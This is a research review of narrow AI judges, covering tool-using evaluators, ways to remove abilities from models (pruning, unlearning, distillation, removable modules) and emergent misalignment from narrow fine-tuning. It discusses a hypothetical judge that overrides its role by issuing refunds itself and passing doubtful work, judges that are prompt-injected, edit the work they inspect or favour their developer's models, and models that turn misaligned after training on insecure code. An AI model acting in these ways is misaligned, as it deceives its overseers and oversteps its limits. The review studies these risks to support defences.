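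Access to the right files seems to matter more than elaborate planning. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which introduced the approach for software projects, added components to its judge one at a time. Agreement with human evaluators rose from 65.0% to 90.4% with the components for mapping a project's files, reading them and locating the relevant ones. Agreement was about 88% for later versions that also had planning and memory. The researchers suggest that unstable plans led the judge to collect inconsistent evidence.

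### What tool access changed in AJ-Bench

AJ-Bench tests whether tools improve judgement. It contains 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts in three domains: web search, data systems (files and databases) and office software. For data systems and office software, Shi and colleagues replayed each attempt so the judge could inspect its final state. They tested 13 models as judges without tools, but for budget reasons ran the full benchmark with tools on only two, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

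Tools raised the average F1 score from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek. The table compares each model without and with tools. False passes are the share of failed attempts, or of incorrect items in a search answer, that the judge accepted.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, F1 | GPT-5 mini, false passes | DeepSeek V3.2, F1 | DeepSeek V3.2, false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
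| Broad search | 61% → 66% | 40% → 18% | 64% → 72% | 44% → 41% |
| Deep search | 68% → 76% | 39% → 37% | 63% → 82% | 21% → 36% |
| Files | 60% → 68% | 42% → 38% | 60% → 73% | 50% → 49% |
| Databases | 66% → 67% | 46% → 35% | 66% → 73% | 70% → 57% |
| Presentations | 45% → 76% | 14% → 16% | 58% → 83% | 11% → 11% |
| Word documents | 48% → 72% | 39% → 28% | 70% → 79% | 39% → 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 64% → 82% | 37% → 9% | 70% → 80% | 33% → 19% |

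F1 improved in every row, but over-crediting did not always fall. DeepSeek still passed about half of the failed file tasks. Its F1 on file tasks rose because it wrongly failed only 9% of the successful attempts, down from 30%. In deep search, it accepted many more correct items but also more incorrect ones.

GPT-5 mini gained most on office software. The published example of an office software transcript lists clicks and drags at screen coordinates, so a judge reading it can tell little about how the slide looks afterwards. Much of this gain probably comes simply from letting the judge see the result.

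Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them, so tools are not a substitute for a capable model. In a smaller test of four more models on three kinds of task, tools helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, where F1 fell from 69.8% to 62.7%.

Most errors occurred after the judge had called a suitable tool. On file tasks, DeepSeek misread the tool's output in about 56% of its errors and reasoned badly from correct evidence in about 37%. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but it passed the attempt because the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

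Shi and colleagues say that judging with tools costs substantially more, but they give no figure. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates the costs for a simpler job, checking whether citations are genuine. Allowing up to five tool calls per citation multiplied the cost by 2.2 for GPT-5.1 and by 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Programs that check citations by fixed rules cost a fraction of a cent per citation.

Giving a judge tools often leaves its verdict unchanged. In a demonstration that Pakzad describes, 35 conference participants compared guardrails with and without tools, and 90% of the verdicts agreed. Some of the agreement may come from judges that had tools but hardly used them. GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2 calls per run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1. Search results sometimes mattered, as when one exposed a factual error and changed a pass to "borderline".

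### Smaller gains on preference tasks

The advantage of agentic judges is much less consistent when they compare two fixed answers. You and colleagues collected or reproduced results for five agentic judges and three reward models that reason before scoring but carry out no separate checks:

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge 8B | Agentic | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
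| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis 7B | Agentic | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| RRM 7B | Reasoning only | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 7B | Reasoning only | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| Think-RM 7B | Reasoning only | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |

TIR-Judge, which can run code, scores highest on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but two of the models without tools score slightly higher on JudgeBench. The other four agentic judges score below all three reasoning models on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

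The judges differ in their base models and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of agentic checking. The survey also uses "agentic" broadly. For example, it includes Multi-Agent Verification, which combines the verdicts of several model calls that each check a different aspect of an answer. This need not involve action in the outside world. The benchmarks also give a judge little to investigate, because both answers are already in the prompt. They are therefore a poor test of whether a judge can find missing evidence, as You et al. acknowledge.

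### What kind of agency do tools add?

A judge can get evidence without deciding how to look for it. A developer can choose the checks in advance and have a fixed script, written in ordinary code, run them. The script can return the verdict itself or pass its findings to a model that has no tools. This lets the system as a whole do more without giving the model any more choices.

Scripts can be very accurate. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a script with an agentic judge on 120 attempts at desktop tasks, using the same checklist. The script matched human verdicts on 113 attempts and the agentic judge on 95. The script could read the application's data directly, while the judge worked from the agent's transcript and screenshots, where a mistake such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell is easy to miss. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for direct access to the data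 as for fixed checks.

The main risk of a script is that it misses what its author did not foresee. Writing one for every task also takes work, and nobody knows how to write one for some questions, such as whether a research report represents its sources fairly. Shi and colleagues found the existing scripts for office tasks too limited to rely on, so they inspected every attempt by hand.

A model that chooses its own checks can follow up on unexpected findings. This makes it somewhat more goal-directed, because it chooses actions for their effects, such as opening a file to see what it contains. But it can still choose its verdict without regard to what happens after it reports.

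Giving the model this choice creates new ways to fail. It may check the wrong thing or stop too early. A web page or file may contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to pass the work. The judge may also alter the work it is supposed to inspect. In AJ-Bench, the judge of office tasks could click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts, so it could edit the document. Shi and colleagues ran it on isolated machines, so a mistake could not damage anyone's real files, but it could still have changed the document being judged.

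A model that pursues an outcome acts to bring about some state of the world. The judge in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) partly fits this description. It joins a simulation as an extra character, creates situations that test another character, and ends the experiment when it has enough evidence. Its goal is still a well-supported verdict, but it influences the behaviour it is judging, and a badly designed situation could cause a failure that would not otherwise have occurred.

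Suppose a developer tells a judge of customer-service agents to make sure customers get their refunds. The judge might issue a missing refund itself and then pass the agent that forgot it. It might also pass doubtful work because a failing verdict would delay the refund. It would then be using its verdict to get customers refunded, which a non-agentic evaluator is supposed to avoid.

Read-only access is the most useful limit on a judge that chooses its own checks. The software around the model should enforce this limit rather than the prompt, for example by using a database account that can't change records. For tasks that require clicking or running code, the judge can work in a disposable copy of the environment, so its actions don't affect the original. Developers can also cap the number of steps and send unresolved cases to a person. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* caps its judge at 50 steps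 per request.

Read-only access doesn't prevent every harm. A prompt injection can still change the verdict, and a judge that can read private records and send web requests could leak the records in those requests. A list of permitted sites reduces the risk of leaks. A developer can also have one system collect evidence and a decision-only judge read it. The judge then has no tools to misuse, but its verdict depends on what the collector includes.

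None of these studies compares all the options on the same evidence. A useful experiment would give the AJ-Bench judges that lack tools a script's report on the final state of each task. If they matched the judges with tools, most of the 13-point gain would come from the evidence, and a narrow evaluator could get that gain without choosing any actions. If they fell short, the result would support the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that AI systems that can act will outperform those that only advise.

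## Can the abilities a narrow role does not need be removed?

A judge that only reads evidence has no use for tools and little use for most of what a general-purpose model knows. A model that checks insurance claims, for example, doesn't need to know virology or Korean. If a developer could remove such abilities, the judge would be narrow in ability as well as in output, and anyone who got around the output restriction would have fewer abilities to exploit. A developer could train a model only on what the role requires, or remove abilities from a general model.

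### Training a narrow model from the start

Michaud and colleagues tested the first approach on an artificial task about parity, which is whether a group of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input is a few switches followed by a string of binary digits. Each switch refers to a fixed group of positions in the string, and the network has to learn from examples which positions belong to each switch. The right answer is 1 if the groups for all the switches that are on contain an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise.

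Suppose the string is 1 0 1 1 0 0, switch A refers to positions 1 and 3, and switch B refers to positions 2 and 4. With only A on, its positions contain two ones, so the answer is 0. With only B on, its positions contain one, so the answer is 1. With both on, there are three ones, so the answer is 1. A network that can already solve A and B gets the combined answer by taking the parity of their two answers, 0 and 1, without going back to the four digits.

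The main experiment had four switches, each with its own four positions in a string of 64 digits. The composite skill was to give the right answer when all four switches were on, which depends on 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples had all four switches on and the rest had only one. Of these, 27 learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, typically needing fewer than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on composite examples alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

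Parity is hard to learn piece by piece, because knowing 15 of the 16 relevant digits gives no information about the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The single-switch examples let a network learn four easy parities first and then combine them. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the four parities and the second combines them. This fits their finding that networks with only one hidden layer learned much more slowly, and that only 19 of 40 succeeded. But even those networks did better than networks trained only on composite examples, so breadth must also help in some other way.

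Similarly, a model may need to learn algebra before it can learn to grade proofs from graded examples. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is on real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad body of text.

### Cutting parts out of a general model

If each skill had its own neurons, a developer could make a general model narrow by deleting the neurons that the role doesn't need. To find them, Michaud and colleagues give each neuron an ablation score:

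s_g = | average of [L(θ) − L(θ without g)] |

Here g is a neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights, θ stands for all the weights, and L is the loss on examples of the skill to keep. If deleting one neuron raises the average loss from 0.20 to 0.21, its score is 0.01, while a neuron whose deletion raises the loss to 0.90 has a score of 0.70. Pruning deletes the neurons with the lowest scores first.

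The researchers tried this on parity networks that had learned two unrelated composite skills. They pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore the first skill with a little extra training. The second skill often partly survived, evidently because some neurons served both skills, although the result varied a lot between networks.

A penalty during training can separate the skills. The group-lasso penalty is

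R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

and training minimises L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty. If its weights were a hundred times smaller, it would add 0.05, but the penalty would push it towards zero just as hard. A neuron that doesn't help with the wanted skill therefore tends to disappear entirely, while a useful one survives because deleting it would raise L. After 10,000 steps of this training on the first skill, Michaud and colleagues could prune the networks further and could no longer recover the second skill.

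They then tried to prune a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, so that it kept only its ability to predict Python code. Pruning made its predictions much worse, but further training on Python soon reversed this. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models predicted Python better than models trained from scratch. The pruned models also beat models made by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one.

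After a moderate amount of further training, however, models that had lost random neurons did about as well as those that had lost the lowest-scoring ones. The scores were estimates, because deleting every neuron in turn would have taken too long, and a better method might have found more structure. But the result gives no sign of a separate set of "Python neurons" that a developer could keep while discarding the rest.

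Michaud and colleagues didn't measure what their pruned language models could still do outside Python. Their experiment therefore shows an efficient way to make a small specialist model, but not that the model has lost any dangerous ability.

### Keeping one field and forgetting the rest

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. Usually the developer lists what the model should forget, which is difficult when the aim is to remove everything harmful. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, list only what the model should keep. They minimise

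L = λ · L_forget + (1 − λ) · L_retain

where L_retain is the average of −log p(x) over the texts to keep, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and L_forget is the average of log p(x) over texts that the model writes itself. Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x.

Minimising L_forget makes the model's predictions less certain. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

L_forget = KL(p ‖ u) − T log V

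where u is the uniform distribution, which gives every possible token the same probability, and KL measures how far p is from it. Since T log V is fixed, training can reduce the loss only by moving p towards u. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. For one token, L_forget is about −0.17. If all four had a probability of 0.25, it would be −1.39, the lowest possible value.

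The forgetting is broad because a model's own text covers whatever the model tends to write about, including subjects the developer never considered. The model forgot less when Sasaki and colleagues used Wikipedia or a large mixed collection of documents instead. L_retain keeps the model's predictions sharp in the chosen field.

The researchers tried this on four small models, with about 52,000 medical instructions as the material to keep. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that led to a reply another model judged unsafe. The two figures in each cell come from two sets of requests. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

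| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Medical multiple-choice accuracy | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 2.0%, 4.6% | 18.1%, 10.2% |
| Medical fine-tuning only | 45.0% | 9.0%, 18.9% | 60.3%, 58.9% |
| Medical fine-tuning and DPO on safe replies | 50.1% | 2.0%, 2.3% | 3.5%, 2.5% |
| Medical fine-tuning and unlearning of listed harms | 47.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 25.5%, 23.3% |
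| Exclusive Unlearning | 44.7% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.1%, 0.2% |

Ordinary medical fine-tuning made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, an example of how narrow training can change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. Exclusive Unlearning almost eliminated unsafe replies and left the model slightly more accurate on medical questions than the original. DPO was nearly as safe on this model and more accurate on the medical questions, but it was less reliably safe on other models. With OLMo 2 7B, jailbreaks still succeeded more than a quarter of the time after DPO, compared with 0.3% or less after Exclusive Unlearning.

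Sasaki and colleagues explain the difference on jailbreaks using the model's internal activations. A jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request more like those for ordinary text, so the request can escape unlearning that targeted only harmful text. Exclusive Unlearning is harder to escape this way because it also covers most ordinary text. The very low rates also depend on a program outside the model, which returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish when it detects that the model's predictions are close to uniform.

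The model lost many harmless abilities as well. Its accuracy fell from 18.5% to zero on school mathematics problems, and from 50.7% to 29.5% on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on easy science questions fell less, from 70.5% to 57.4%. Many of the general questions it could still handle were about biology or health. Whether an ability survives therefore depends on how similar its subject is to medicine inside the model, and a developer can't control precisely which abilities are kept.

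Sasaki and colleagues also found that further training reverses the forgetting. When they fine-tuned one of their models on 400 examples from a general instruction set, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. They conclude that the harmful abilities were suppressed rather than erased, and recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards. A company can meet that condition by keeping its judge on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights.

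### Why suppressed abilities come back

A model that behaves as if it had never learned something may still have traces of it in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another of the same design on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages were practically identical to those of the English-only model. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

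The researchers also trained a third model, with random initial weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It had copied the behaviour without the hidden traces of Korean, because Korean had never shaped its weights.

This suggests a practical method: suppress the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning, then distil the result into a fresh network. In the experiments with Korean, and in others that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, the distilled models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned ones. Since training a fresh network is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation:

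θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · β · N

Here N is random noise and β is its scale. An α of 0 leaves the old weights unchanged, and an α of 1 removes them entirely. A larger α makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a model Google had already trained. The method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%, and the trade-off between the two was no better than with some other methods. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% as much as its original training used. Companies already distil large models into small ones to save money, so unlearning before distilling would add little to the cost of a judge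 made this way.

Removed knowledge can return without further training. Companies often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values (four bits). Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Forgetting That Sticks* that this partly reversed the effects of the unlearning methods that had worked best on Llama 3.1 8B. Those methods spread their changes over 8 billion weights, so each weight moves by only about 0.000001. The smallest gap between neighbouring rounded values is about 0.0008, so rounding erases most of the changes. To prevent this, the researchers change only about 3% of the weights and enlarge any change too small to survive rounding. A developer should therefore test the compressed model as well as the original.

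### Storing knowledge in removable parts

Developers can also decide in advance where the network will store what it learns. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, texts on a chosen subject update only a reserved part of the network. After training, the developer sets that part to zero.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. On articles labelled as biology, training changed only the reserved weights. On articles labelled as other subjects, the model ran with those weights set to zero, so it learned to work without them. On articles with uncertain labels, training could change all the weights.

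Filtering biology out of the training data is simpler, but filters make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology texts, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous. Using it would have discarded more than 8% of the training data. Gradient routing copes better with texts that a classifier misses, because those texts still mostly update the reserved weights, which have already specialised in the subject.

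On Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, although it needed about 6% more computation. The removal was also hard to reverse. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of training, as many as with strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text in a random direction.

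Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own module. The output of a layer is

h_out = Σ_i m_i · E_i(h_in)

where E_1 is the main network, which is always on, and each other E_i is a small module for one subject. Setting m_i to 0 removes a module, so a developer could turn on virology for a vaccine laboratory and turn it off for everyone else. For five combinations of subjects, training one such model costs a fifth as much as training five models on filtered data. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. It also resisted relearning about as well, though the attacker had only about half a million tokens of training text.

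A model can still infer things about a removed subject from other subjects. In one test, Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories but left out those about deadlines. It still predicted deadline stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did 65% of the way through its training. When they used a removable module instead, the figure was 61%.

Both methods require the developer to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) adapts the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token.

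Jin and colleagues add eight new experts to each layer. These start as copies of the experts that hazardous text activates more often than general text does. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed.

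| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, fine-tuned with the new experts temporarily restored | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned without them | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

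Deleting the experts removed only part of the knowledge. The rest was in the old experts and in parts of the network that all tokens use, so the method also needs RMU. But deletion combined with RMU survived fine-tuning much better than RMU alone.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the results from fine-tuning with the new experts temporarily restored, such as the 42.8% for Qwen3.5. Those experts absorb most of the hazardous knowledge that returns during fine-tuning, and the company deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have them, so the 63.0% scored by the version fine-tuned without them is a better guide to what that person could recover. A deliberate attack would probably recover more, since this fine-tuning contained no life-science material.

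The removal also affected harmless knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the reduced Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on ten biology and health subjects in a general-knowledge test and 83.2% on the other subjects. With RMU alone, the scores were 85.8% and 84.2%.

Leaving the knowledge out of a model's training from the start may be the most durable option. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports that models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered data stayed resistant after 300 million tokens of training on text about biological threats. But only an organisation that can afford to pretrain a model can use this method, and it has to decide what to leave out before it knows which judges it will need.

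### Can a model judge work that it can't do?

To make a judge narrow, a developer has to know which abilities judging requires. Judging a task is sometimes much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The checker still needs some mathematics, but less than the solver.

A judge needs even less ability if it is given the right answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 marked answers to mathematics exam questions by comparing them with the official answers. On 70,431 answers that a simple program could also mark, GPT-5 and the program gave the same mark 99.31% of the time. The program can't do mathematics, so marking these answers mostly meant recognising that "35" and "the answer is 35" are the same.

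Something similar can happen in law. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked a model's answers to questions about statutes. Given the official answers and the relevant documents, they reached high agreement (a kappa of 0.88) without needing specialised legal expertise. However, a reference answer isn't always enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared a model's marks with those of the human examiners on an exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber, and found that the two diverged. Part of that exam asks candidates to apply the law to a case, and a good answer there can differ greatly from the reference.

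Supplying a reference answer also shifts the difficult work to the person or model that writes it. GPT-5.6, for example, had to write the references for Jev. Without a reference, a judge may have to solve the problem itself, and Jev fell furthest behind GPT-6 on problems that required this.

A judge without a reference may also lack facts. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a judge that doesn't know the latest COVID-19 guidelines and so may prefer the more outdated of two answers. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) goes further with a formal argument, which assumes that competence and safe judgement in a specialised field depend on the same knowledge. The argument makes the problem precise, but because it assumes this overlap, it doesn't show how much of the knowledge is shared in a real model.

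The overlap matters most for safety filters. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons has to recognise such help, so removing its knowledge of hazardous biology could make it a worse filter. Unrelated abilities, such as writing malicious software, would be better candidates for removal.

None of these removal experiments tested how well the reduced models could judge. Researchers could test this directly with the models from which Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division. The models would mark answers to multiplication problems, first without an answer key and then with one. If they could mark accurately only with the key, then marking without it requires the ability that was removed.

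### Removing planning or goals

The experiments described here removed subjects and skills such as languages, arithmetic, biology and hacking, but none tried to remove planning or the pursuit of goals. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) covered more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and found that most unlearning requests concern particular texts, while others concern people, books, biases or capabilities. Planning could in principle count as a capability, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats limits on an agent's autonomy separately from unlearning. Its examples of things to unlearn are knowledge of biological hazards and the realistic editing of nude images.

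Planning would be harder to remove than knowledge of a subject. Most unlearning methods need examples of what to forget and examples of what to keep, but recipes, proofs, court opinions and repair manuals all contain plans. Researchers would also struggle to check the result. Lee and colleagues could compare their model with one that had never seen Korean, but nobody could train a useful language model only on text that contains no plans.

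A judge also needs some of the same skills. Marking a proof or tracing what a program does requires working through several steps in sequence, and assessing an AI agent requires following its plan. Michaud and colleagues raise the related question of whether general models consist of many separate skills or rely on a single general method. If the skills are separate, a developer should in principle be able to extract the useful ones. If the models rely on a single method, a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one, and planning in order to judge may be inseparable from planning in order to act.

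Exclusive Unlearning may have weakened planning by accident, since the medical version of Llama 3.2 3B could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems, which take several steps. But Sasaki and colleagues didn't test whether it could still plan within medicine, the field they trained it to retain.

Removing a model's knowledge or its ability to plan does not necessarily remove its goals. A chess engine has no knowledge outside chess and still plays to win. If a judge favours its own developer's models, removing its knowledge of chemistry would leave that preference in place, although the judge could do less harm with it. Even a judge that couldn't plan at all could act on that preference by giving those models' answers a slightly higher score each time.

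## Does training for a narrow task change behaviour outside it?

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it behaves on others. Fine-tuning on harmless medical data made Llama 3.2 3B more willing to answer harmful requests. When the training examples are themselves bad, a model may give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to the training task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This raises the question of whether fine-tuning a judge on verdicts can have the same effect.

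### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model for a narrow task can change its behaviour outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes advised people to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violence to those who wanted money fast, or argued that humanity should be wiped out (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

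*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but gave the user a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intention matters. Slipping a flaw into someone's code suggests malice in a way that giving one to a teacher who asked for it does not.

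The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The effect also varied by model, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

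### Replications on newer models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all 13 models, larger models tended to show a stronger effect (r = 0.67).

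In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among eight open models, but their largest had only 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated

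Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If the share of deceptive answers rises from 0.20 to 0.60, Δ is 0.50, because half of the possible increase has occurred.

The average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.2 for four other models. The two newest models had the lowest averages, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, although Gemma's Δ for deception was 0.425. The Qwen result is relevant to evaluators because developers have built several decision-only judges from that model. However, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which changed the attention layers in only 16 of Qwen's 64 blocks, so a method that changed more of the model might have had more effect.

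Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but Δ for discrimination was 0.18. A developer who used only the original questions would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Small details of the training data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the replies differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

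### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful advice in general or only about medicine. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models tend to learn the broader lesson. They showed that a model can learn the narrow one if training also penalises it for drifting from its original predictions. They then compared the narrow and general solutions. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) explains that the general solution fitted the training data better for the same size of change to the weights, and held up better when the researchers disturbed it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a little further training of the narrow solution without the penalty made the misalignment spread again.

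This explains why the change is general, but not what the model has learned. One proposal is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knows from pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, broke GPT-4o's activations down into many features. The feature that most effectively pushed the original model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting such features brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

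Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each test question were from its average activations for the training data. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to make a model act evil, distance made no difference.

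The last result is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to a different character everywhere. But persona features could still play a role, because the steering experiments show that they can cause misalignment. These features might produce the bad answers, while similarity to the training data determines which questions activate them.

### What reduces the effect

One remedy penalises change outside the task. The developer trains on

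L = L_task + λ · KL

where KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another is to mix in ordinary examples. Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by choosing examples that misaligned models predict much worse than aligned ones do, and leaving out refusals.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, states the unwanted trait in the training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with training replies that are always in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but answers in English once the developer removes that sentence. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training does less to make it the model's default. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant"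 to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 on three datasets.

Kaczér and colleagues compared these remedies on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions after fine-tuning on four kinds of bad data.

| Remedy | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
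| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% ordinary data, specially selected | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% |

The penalty can also stop a model from learning what it is meant to learn. On algebra problems with the meanings of the symbols swapped, models trained with the penalty scored 0% to 1%, compared with 30% to 38% without it. A judge that has to apply an unusual rubric might have the same problem. However, the penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

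Stopping training early may also help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming significantly misaligned. Using an earlier copy never worked with reckless medical advice, which is closer to the questions in their test. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, reports that none of 29 learning-rate schedules, tested on one model and one dataset, improved broad alignment without raising the training loss. Both findings can be true if a model reaches nearly its full task score before its training loss stops falling.

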